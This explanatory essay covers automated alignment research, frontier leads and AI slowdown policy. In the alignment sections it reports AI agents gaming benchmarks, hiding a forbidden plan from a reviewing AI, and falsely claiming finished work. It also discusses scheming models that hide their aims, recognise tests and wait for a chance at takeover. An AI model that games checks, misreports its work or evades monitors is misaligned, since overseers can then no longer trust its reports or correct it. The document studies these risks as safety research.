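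The calculation assumes that capability research speeds up more than alignment research, which is uncertain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper, gives a reason to expect it. Capability researchers can train a model, score it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they rely on indirect tests and judge what the results imply. Redwood, however, expects extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, to help alignment work more than capability work. The gap would then narrow as AI labour became plentiful. Capability research also has slow parts, such as large training runs. The tripling is hypothetical, and the share of its research that Anthropic says Claude led in August 2026 implies a speed-up factor of at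 most about 1.35.

### What AI has done in alignment research

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had begun to automate parts of the cycle by early 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that fine-tunes a model, with very little human help, to reduce safety failures such as flattery and political bias.

In April, Anthropic published an experiment on how a weak model can train a stronger one, which will matter if people ever have to supervise AI more able than themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the experiment as a test of whether AI can help alignment research keep up. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23% in seven. The agents' 800 hours of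 work cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

The August study by Chen and colleagues is broader. They chose ten failures for which public benchmarks exist:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source doesn't support
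- social bias
- violations of privacy
- reward hacking, or meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and posted the score where the others could see it. The agents couldn't see the test questions or use a stronger model to produce training data. The researchers mainly measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. If a model gave honest answers 40% of the time and training raised that to 85%, the method closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75%. The researchers took the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve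 one of them scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents found improvements for all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In most cases they also reduced misbehaviour in Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations designed to provoke the model. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise.

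The comparison with people was less even than the headline results suggest. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and gave each up to eight hours to propose a method. The researchers couldn't see how their methods performed and improve them, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people proposed ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. But on three of those seven, the agents had little to beat, because no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's first attempts. When the best methods are compared, Anthropic says the agents' did 20% better than the humans'.

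Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison. They think the results support a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine the best ones. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

Another experiment more closely resembles work on near-dangerous systems. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the ten failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit used to score it, and the audit covered only those ten failures. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and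 158 on a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI. The result is encouraging for developers who use each system to align a slightly stronger one, but it doesn't show that a much weaker system could do the same.

These experiments show that AI can shorten some cycles from months to hours. Five agents working for 48 hours on about 150 methods spent roughly an hour and a half on each. But this speed depends on having a quick test. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only during days of independent work, and that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. If a failure happens in one of every 1,000 long runs, researchers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and as many again to be reasonably sure that a fix has worked. With enough chips, they can do the runs in parallel, but each still takes days.

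### Human review as a bottleneck

Chen and colleagues say that human researchers' time still limits progress on alignment failures, because people have to propose a method, run the experiment and check that the fix works elsewhere. Their agents took over much of this work, but people still had to choose and validate the benchmarks, which need adjusting as models improve. The agents also produced 1,601 methods, far too many for people to check by hand. At two hours each, reviewing them all would take one person about 80 working weeks. The researchers therefore had other AI systems approve the code before it ran, and checked the records for cheating afterwards.

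The researchers found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewing system. None of the methods the researchers reported as best came from cheating. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and their reasoning often revealed the cheating.

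Bowkis and colleagues think review will be hardest when no benchmark can settle the question, such as whether a body of evidence shows a new system to be safe. Experts may disagree about such a judgement, or may all be wrong in the same way. The danger they describe exists even without sabotage. If developers train research agents to win human approval, the mistakes that survive will be the ones people are least likely to notice. The mistakes may also be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. And because the agents share training data and often the same weights, ten studies by ten agents may all contain the same error.

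Developers' own reports contain early signs of the problem. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch most such cases fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that to get harder as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers, unlike most scientists, can't rely on later experiments to expose earlier mistakes, because the experiment that exposes an over-optimistic safety assessment may be the release of a misaligned system. They also describe a plan in which each generation of AI helps assess the next. If each assessment independently had a 95% chance of being sound, six in a row would all be sound about 74% of the time. Rushing human review to fit in more rounds could lower each assessment's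 chance of being sound, so an estimate of the work possible should allow time for careful review.

The August study is consistent with this argument. Chen and colleagues chose well-characterised failures so that benchmarks, rather than human opinion, could decide whether a fix worked. The two papers suggest that the share of a cycle that AI can't speed up may be small for failures with quick, reliable tests and large for judging whether a system is safe overall. An analyst should estimate these two shares separately instead of using a single figure such as 60%.

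### Whether the lessons carry over

All this work could still fail on the first system able to take over the world, if earlier systems behaved well only because they thought an attempt was too likely to fail. Suppose four successive generations would have a 1%, 10%, 40% and 90% chance of succeeding at a takeover, and each has aims its developers didn't intend but would attempt a takeover only if its chance were above 80%. Researchers would see three generations behave well, conclude that their methods worked, and be wrong about the fourth. Bowkis and colleagues add that more capable systems can misbehave in more ways, including some that weaker systems could never have shown, so researchers have more to look for.

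Those who expect gradual change reply that researchers will rarely face a system very different from the last one they tested. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach, which assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't jump far when inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. If so, developers can test their methods at each step, discover mistaken assumptions as they appear, and plan only a few steps ahead. Shah and colleagues accept that a single leap from today's chatbots to AI that could replace all human work would very probably bring a major unforeseen problem.

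Their assumption is about steps of capability and doesn't limit calendar speed. They think it plausible that AI will accelerate its own development, leaving very little time to notice and react to problems, and say that AI may therefore have to do more of the safety work. Calendar time still matters if part of the work can't be sped up. If a new generation arrives every two months and a full round of testing takes three, developers must either wait or build the next system before they have finished learning from the last.

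Another reply is that each generation can help to align the next. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that continuity makes this more likely to work even if takeoff is fairly fast, because the helper is never far behind the system it helps to align. Redwood adds that the first AI systems given this job need only be good enough to make their successors better at it, after which the process could sustain itself. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this is possible but unsure how hard it is to achieve. It recommends handing the work to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, since weaker systems are less likely to be scheming.

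These replies answer the worry about unfamiliar abilities better than the worry about a system waiting for its chance. If the helper and its successor have the same hidden aims, the helper has a reason to report no problems. Researchers can try to expose such a system early by simulating the opportunity it is waiting for, but a capable model may recognise the test. Because of this risk, Chen and colleagues rejected fixes that made their larger models better at recognising tests.

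The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Methods that the agents developed on small models continued to work on larger ones, which favours the gradualists. But the largest increase in model size was 4.7-fold, and Davidson's best guess is that AI that can automate all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times more effective compute than AI that can automate a fifth of them. Model size and effective compute are different quantities, but the test covered a small part of that gap. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

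Anthropic's experience with its own released models is less encouraging. In its September assessment, the company said that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The models couldn't take over anything, and nobody has shown that they were hiding long-term plans. But the case does show that tests can miss serious misbehaviour in an ordinary new model, even without a sudden leap in ability. It also fits the gradualists' main point, that people can learn from failures they survive.

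The two sides mostly disagree about *h*, the share of flaws in the earlier formula that no available test reveals. If *h* is 10%, going from three rounds to six cuts the remaining flaws from 21% to 11%. If *h* is 50%, it cuts them only from 56% to 51%. Someone who believes *h* is 50% should put much less weight on gaining time for more of the same tests, and much more on finding new kinds of test.

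A developer can collect some evidence about *h*. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which failures a new generation will have, using only what people knew about the previous one. A developer could also do this by hand, listing the failures it expects before releasing a model and later counting the serious ones it missed. The record would provide little evidence about a system that successfully hides its aims, so it gives a minimum for *h*. But if the developer missed half the serious failures in its last two models, it has no good reason to assume it will miss only a tenth in the next.

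## Measuring the lead of the frontier over its followers

A rival may overtake a developer that pauses to look for new kinds of tests. How long the developer can pause depends on its lead, meaning how far ahead it is of a particular follower. Officials and journalists usually give the lead as one number, such as six months. That number means little unless they also specify who is leading whom, at what, and whether the comparison includes models that developers have built but not released.

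### Who is ahead, of whom, and at what

The leading American companies are only weeks apart. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 data, first place passed from OpenAI to Google on 18 November 2025, back to OpenAI on 11 December, to Google again on 19 February 2026 and back to OpenAI on 5 March. Google's two leads lasted 23 and 14 days. Even these may not be real, because the OpenAI model that ended the second lead scored 157.7 against 156.6 for Google's, and Epoch's error ranges for the two overlap almost completely. Some earlier leads lasted much longer. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, held first place longer than any other model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

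The American lead over China differs from the lead of closed models over open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The two are hard to tell apart at present because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, as Epoch AI notes in its comparison of the countries. That could change, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions signs that the Chinese company Alibaba is moving towards closed releases. If the best Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, open-weight models would fall further behind while China's position stayed the same. Officials who set export controls need to know the gap between the countries, while those worried about criminals need the gap between closed and open models. That gap is longer for criminals without a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research, includes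 a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year.

Measuring a different capability can reverse the conclusion about the lead. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed, partly because K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on the text leaderboard of Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. The top models had been converging on Arena for years. War on the Rocks, a defence policy site, cites Stanford's AI Index as showing that the gap there between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%.

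A week after K3's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published hacking test results in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 also failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire reads the assessment as putting K3 about six months behind. Both accounts could be accurate, since people may like a chatbot's answers as much as a rival's even if it is much weaker at hacking.

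### What the 2026 measurements found

The table gives the main estimates. The figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from CAISI (2026), the figures for GLM-5.2 from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the rest from Epoch. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, are Chinese companies.

| Follower | Capability tested | Months behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
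| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General index | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | General index | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, evaluated April 2026 | Five fields, including non-public tests | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | Hacking | 4 on short tasks, almost 7 on long attacks |
| GLM-5.3, reported October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

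Epoch's data can support a lag of four, six or eight and a half months for open-weight models, depending on how the lag is measured. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and measured the lag from the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. It re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted a model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. A model that is probably a little worse can therefore count as level. When Epoch required a higher score instead, the lag rose from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took eight and a half months to cover.

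The lag also grows each day without a new open-weight release. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 was at least five months behind under the stricter rule. By 28 May, with no better open-weight model available, it was at least six months behind. A single measurement on a release day will therefore make the follower look closer to the frontier than it usually is.

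Public tests also tend to understate the frontier's lead. Developers can tune a model to tests whose questions are available, and Epoch thinks makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on a set CAISI committed to in advance, which included two benchmarks whose questions aren't public. The difference came from the less familiar tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on a standard set of graduate-level science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on a private test that asks models to rewrite software in another programming language.

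CAISI combined the tests using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On its scale, a model that scores 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

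*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open models and the frontier by almost a factor of two. It also says that tests can overstate the gap when testers, to keep their questions private, run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly. To rule this out, CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on chips it rented itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

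In the hacking comparison, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and separately tested models on long attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier on the short tasks but only a model from almost seven months earlier on the long attacks. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. For most of 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warns that the open models matched closed ones from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months might mean that the gap has since widened, or only that Epoch used different tests.

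Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* has since reported that China's lag behind the United States could widen to nine months, because the United States has restricted chip rentals in other Asian countries and American companies have made their models harder to copy. This is a forecast, and both causes could weaken if Chinese companies find other suppliers or learn to train on Chinese chips.

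### A lead in months and a lead in capability

All of these estimates measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the AI benchmark commentator scaling01, distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Analysts usually report the first figure because the second is a forecast. The two are equal while both sides improve at the same steady pace, and differ when one of them speeds up.

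Suppose that two developers progress at the same pace, with the follower four months behind. In month 0, the leader's AI takes over enough of the research to make the leader five times as fast, while the follower continues at the old pace. The table shows progress in months at the old pace, measured from the leader's position in month 0.

| Month | Leader's position | Follower's position | Backward-looking lead (months) | Distance between them |
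|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | −2 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 12 | 60 | 8 | 10.4 | 52 |

For the first four months, the usual measure of the lead, the lag in months, doesn't change, because the follower is still covering ground that the leader crossed at its old speed. Over those months, the distance between them grows fivefold. An official who watched only the lag would notice nothing until month 4, when the follower would already need 20 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current position.

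The lead then depends on whether the follower can speed up too. If it reaches the same kind of AI in month 4 and also becomes five times as fast, the lead stays at four months but now equals 20 months of progress at the old pace. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles with every four months of old-pace progress, the follower would go from one doubling behind to five. When the leader's models could complete 16-hour tasks, the follower's would manage half-hour tasks instead of eight-hour ones. If the follower lacks the chips to run enough AI researchers, the lead grows in months too. *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives this as a reason to expect a wider capability gap even if the gap in computing power stays fixed.

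The effect was still small in 2026. At a speed-up of 1.35, the most that Anthropic's August figure implies, a four-month lead would equal 5.4 months of progress at the old pace. But even without any acceleration, a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of tests, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but by then the frontier had jumped to 60 with Claude Fable 5. Anyone reporting a lead should therefore give the capability gap along with the months, and ask the leading developers how fast their own research is going.

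### Copying, theft and hidden models

A measured lead partly reflects how much the follower has learned from the leader. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could keep up. It could invent better methods, although companies with more chips can run more experiments and usually pay researchers more. It could copy methods that others have shown to work. For instance, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Or it could train on the leader's outputs, which is usually called distillation.

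Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the computing power needed several-fold, which isn't enough to make up for a tenfold shortage. It also transfers some skills better than others. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a model about a fifth of the size, the smaller one scored 93% on a mathematics benchmark, against 97% for R1, but only 49% on graduate-level science questions, against 72%. A follower may therefore look closer to the frontier on the skills it copied than it is in general.

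The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of copying its models through over 16 million exchanges from more than 24,000 accounts. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that protecting model weights does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. Other Chinese companies can then learn from the first copier's model. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

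ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much distillation narrows the lead. The leading American developers have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation reduces this lead by 6.5 months, leaving about the gap that Epoch observes. This match gives the estimate some support, but evidence on distillation is scarce, and several other combinations of assumptions would also leave a gap of six or seven months. The article suggests that followers probably gain more than 6.5 months, because they can also buy training data cheaply a few months after the leaders paid full price.

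If the Chinese lag is shorter partly because American companies sell access to their best models, those companies can change it. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects copiers to find ways round them. The defences mainly hide a model's reasoning. They can't hide the edits and commands the model sends to a customer's computer when it writes software, and writing software is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

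Published leads are too short because they leave out models that companies keep for internal use. Epoch dates models by their release, but a ChinaTalk article argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models back for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds two months to the American lead. Theft and secret projects would make the published lead too long. If someone stole the weights of the best American model, the thief's lag would fall to zero that day, and no benchmark would show it until the thief released or used the model. With 16 times the thief's chips, the owner could still run 16 times as many copies, which might soon restore its lead in a takeoff driven by AIs doing research.

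### Time to slow down and time to prepare

A lead gives its holder time to slow down before a follower overtakes it. It also gives everyone else time to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads. AISI calls this preparation time, and Toner proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for it in 2025. This period runs from the day defenders can first use or study a capability to the day anyone can use it without safeguards.

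Deciding whether a company can pause and estimating how long society has to adapt require measuring the lead over different followers. A company considering a pause needs to know its lead over the rival most likely to overtake it, including that rival's unreleased models. Adaptation time ends when any developer first publishes the weights of a model with the dangerous capability, even if that developer's other products are weak. A company nine months ahead of all its rivals would give society no adaptation time if it published its own weights. Publication is also permanent, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

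If a developer keeps a model to itself for two months before release, its lead over its rivals is two months longer than the published figure. Defenders gain nothing from those two months unless the developer gives them early access.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would bring their hacking skills to open-weight models between August and November. Nobody has shown that any open-weight model fully matched them by then, but some could already carry out serious attacks in tests. K3 completed AISI's whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, whereas GLM-5.2 had reached only step 11 on average. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The price of an attack can also fall as a capability spreads. For hacking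 tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, AISI estimates a cost of $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices.

Whether six months is enough depends on who has to adapt. Within six months, a browser maker could probably shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. A hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years couldn't replace it all in that time, and would need some other protection, such as disconnecting old machines from the internet. As with warnings, a planner can subtract the time needed to prepare from the time available. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* offers the rule of thumb that whatever worries people about the best American AI will come from China about six months later. Based on the figures in the table, the gap may be shorter for some skills.

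Distillation also affects the two uses differently. It shortens adaptation time directly, but is a smaller threat to a leader that wants to slow down, because copying a model's answers or techniques mainly helps a company draw level. Of the three ways of keeping up, only better methods could take a follower past the leader. A ChinaTalk article goes further and argues that if American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. This assumes that the Chinese companies couldn't make up the loss by other means, such as spending more on their own research, which they would have a strong reason to try once they had drawn level.

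### Whether a larger lead is better

Writers on takeoff disagree about whether to hope for a large lead or a small one. Kokotajlo's conditions for a slow takeoff include many projects sharing in the progress. Davidson worries that a project far ahead of the rest could gain a large enough advantage to dominate the world. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). He argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will pass them.

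Part of the disagreement is about whether loss of control or a seizure of power is the greater danger. Suppose that each developer who builds a dangerous system has an independent 5% chance of losing control of it. If eight developers build one, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. If a single developer with a long lead builds one, the chance is only 5%, but that developer might use its position to seize power. Assuming that eight developers would reliably prevent one another from seizing power, the single developer is safer only if its chance of doing so is below about 30%. The more likely someone thinks accidents are, and the more they trust whichever developer would lead, the longer the lead they will want.

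The calculation leaves out how competitors affect one another. Eight developers in a close race may each take more risks than one would alone, which would raise the 5%, but they may also share safety methods and expose one another's failures, which would lower it. A long lead also doesn't make a leader careful. A developer nine months ahead that spends none of that time on safety gains only power over the others, and if progress were five times faster than before, its lead would equal 45 months of progress at the old pace.

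Amodei's case also assumes that democracies would use the time, that Chinese developers would keep going at full speed while American ones slowed, and that a democratic government with a large lead would not abuse it. Anthropic, in its scenarios for 2028, adds that the leading countries will shape the rules and norms for AI, which is a reason to want a lead even if nobody ever slows down. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, draws the opposite conclusion about pausing from a similar estimate, saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". The 80,000 Hours article replies that China is keeping up only because it has American help.

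Amodei and Davidson need not conflict, because a country can have a large lead without any one company having one. The 2026 measurements fit this pattern, with the United States roughly seven months ahead of China but the leading American companies only weeks apart. No American company can therefore pause for long on its own without losing its place, though a rule that bound them all could use the national lead to allow a longer pause. Davidson's worry would then shift from the companies to the government that controls them. A national lead also creates the danger Chan and colleagues describe, that a rival may strike first because it expects to lose later.

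How the leader widens the gap also matters. Export controls and defences against distillation slow the follower. Having AI do more of the leader's own research also widens the gap, but it brings dangerous systems sooner, and in the example above the lead in months didn't grow until the follower reached the point where the leader had sped up. A country that accelerates so that it can slow down later could use up the time it was trying to gain.

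Nobody Qian asked in Washington could name a lead that would be large enough. She thinks the obstacle is more fear of China than any benchmark, and that people point to Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use the extra power for AI. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Her argument is strongest against people who make a larger lead a condition for slowing down but never give a figure, because no measurement could satisfy them. It doesn't show that the present lead is enough, since that depends on what the leader would do with the time.

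## Deciding how much delay to seek and at which capability level

People who want to slow AI development have to decide how much time to seek and how capable AI should be when the delay happens. How much time they can get depends mainly on who agrees to slow down. The best capability level depends on what they want the time for and what might go wrong while they wait.

### One developer slowing down, or all of them

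Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint by a single developer from collective restraint. The first kind includes "burning a lead", in which the leading developer slows down and works on safety until its closest follower has nearly caught up. The leader can do this without other companies' agreement or any power over them. But the delay can last only as long as the lead, and the leading American companies were only weeks apart on published scores in 2026. Companies that race to get a lead they can burn also shorten one another's leads.

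A developer can keep developing AI slowly even after its rivals pass it, which Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race. It could then put more of its resources into safety research that everyone can use, but whoever stayed in the race would still create the danger.

Collective restraint can last longer than restraint by the leader alone because the followers slow down too. Within one country, a government can impose it by law. Carlsmith is more hopeful about that than about agreements between rival states, which have no government above them. Carlsmith thinks the race between states may be closer to a stag hunt, where each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to. Many people instead describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

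In Carlsmith's example, extinction has a 50% chance if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too. If it is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk in exchange for a stronger position if people survive. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad you think a world led by your rival would be. If extinction scores 0, a world your country leads scores 1, a world your rival leads scores *b*, and survival under joint restraint scores halfway between the last two, then rushing alone is worth 0.5 and joint restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *b*)/2. Joint restraint is therefore better whenever *b* is above about 0.11, so a government would prefer to rush against a rival that held back only if it considered that rival's victory almost as bad as extinction. A government that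 doesn't believe in the extinction risk would also rush, and Carlsmith accepts that such a player could ruin the outcome for everyone.

### How much time political will could buy

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts five possibilities, one more than the title lists, by how much political will they need.

| Plan | What it depends on | Time gained for safety work |
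|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government securing time for safety | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company burning its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Almost none |
| E | Hardly anyone making an effort | None |

Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one person's judgements, and the plans differ in much more than time, since Plan A also assumes heavy spending on safety and governments that take the danger seriously. If time alone explained the 68-point difference, each of the ten years would reduce the risk by 6.8 points on average. Time probably explains less than that, and the first years probably matter more than the last.

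Plan A has the lowest risk, but Greenblatt thinks people should work mainly on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Someone choosing where to work has to consider both how good a plan is and how much their effort would change its chances. Plan C's upper end of nine months looks optimistic, given how close the American companies were to each other in 2026. Plan B could use the national lead, which is longer.

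### Why the total length is the wrong target

Delays of equal length can differ greatly in value depending on the capability level at which they occur. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, uses "critical window" for the range of capability where preparation achieves the most. For alignment, this is roughly the period when researchers have near-dangerous systems to study. A short pause before the window opens delays the window without lengthening it.

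In the earlier example, near-dangerous systems are those that can complete tasks of between 16 and 512 hours, and task length doubles every four months. If the best models can now complete four-hour tasks, then with no delay they enter the range in month 8 and leave it in month 28. The table compares this with three ways of pausing for six months.

| Plan | Frontier leaves the range | Time spent in the range |
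|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 28 | 20 months |
| Pause at 4-hour tasks | Month 34 | 20 months |
| The same pause, followed by catching up | Month 30 | 16 months |
| Pause at 256-hour tasks | Month 34 | 26 months |

In the third row, chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, and developers used the stored progress to gain one doubling as soon as they entered the range. felipecalerof calls this stored progress an overhang and its release a snapback. In this case, the early pause leaves researchers 16 months with near-dangerous systems instead of 20, although it still delays the end of the range by two months.

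The six months in the last row may also be worth more than six ordinary months. If AI makes alignment researchers 1.6 times as fast, as in the earlier example where it can't speed up 60% of their work, they would finish work in that time that used to take more than nine months.

Nobody will know exactly where the range begins, so felipecalerof prefers a brake that governments can adjust, such as a slowly rising cap on computing power, to a single pause that they have to time correctly. The best capability level for a delay also rises, because once researchers have learned most of what they can from one generation of systems, they need slightly more capable ones to make much further progress.

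A pause on large training runs would also leave most research unrestricted. According to felipecalerof, final training runs use only about 10% of the computing power that companies spend on research and development. A company could use the other 90% to develop better algorithms throughout the pause. felipecalerof therefore proposes restricting all research computing with a hard cap, a progressive tax below it, and a limit on single training runs as a backstop.

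### Where three rules would add time

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals include a cap on risk and three ways for the US government to slow US AI companies. The simplest of the three is a full pause, which the government could impose by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A pause adds time at whatever capability level the frontier has reached. Companies could still partly get around it by generating training data beforehand, and their staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The project regards the pause as a stopgap until a government can introduce rules that allow training to resume.

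The second option sets minimum shares of a company's computing power for certain uses. A company might have to spend 70% on outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, which would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable. It would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, because otherwise its customers could do the restricted research for it.

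The publication requirement is meant to spare the regulator from distinguishing safety research from capability research. A company that secretly used the 25% to improve its models would use its own computing power and then have to share the results with its competitors. But companies might also keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, so researchers would learn less about the latest models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the publication rules work. Even with working rules, it assumes in its modelling that the published work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power.

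Fixed shares add most of their time early, at relatively low levels of capability, because an accelerating takeoff spends most of its time there. Suppose that the step from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI takes 18 months at full speed, with 10 months for the first third of the progress, five for the second and three for the last. A rule that lengthens every stage by the same proportion and adds a year overall would add 6.7 months to the first stage, 3.3 to the second and two to the last.

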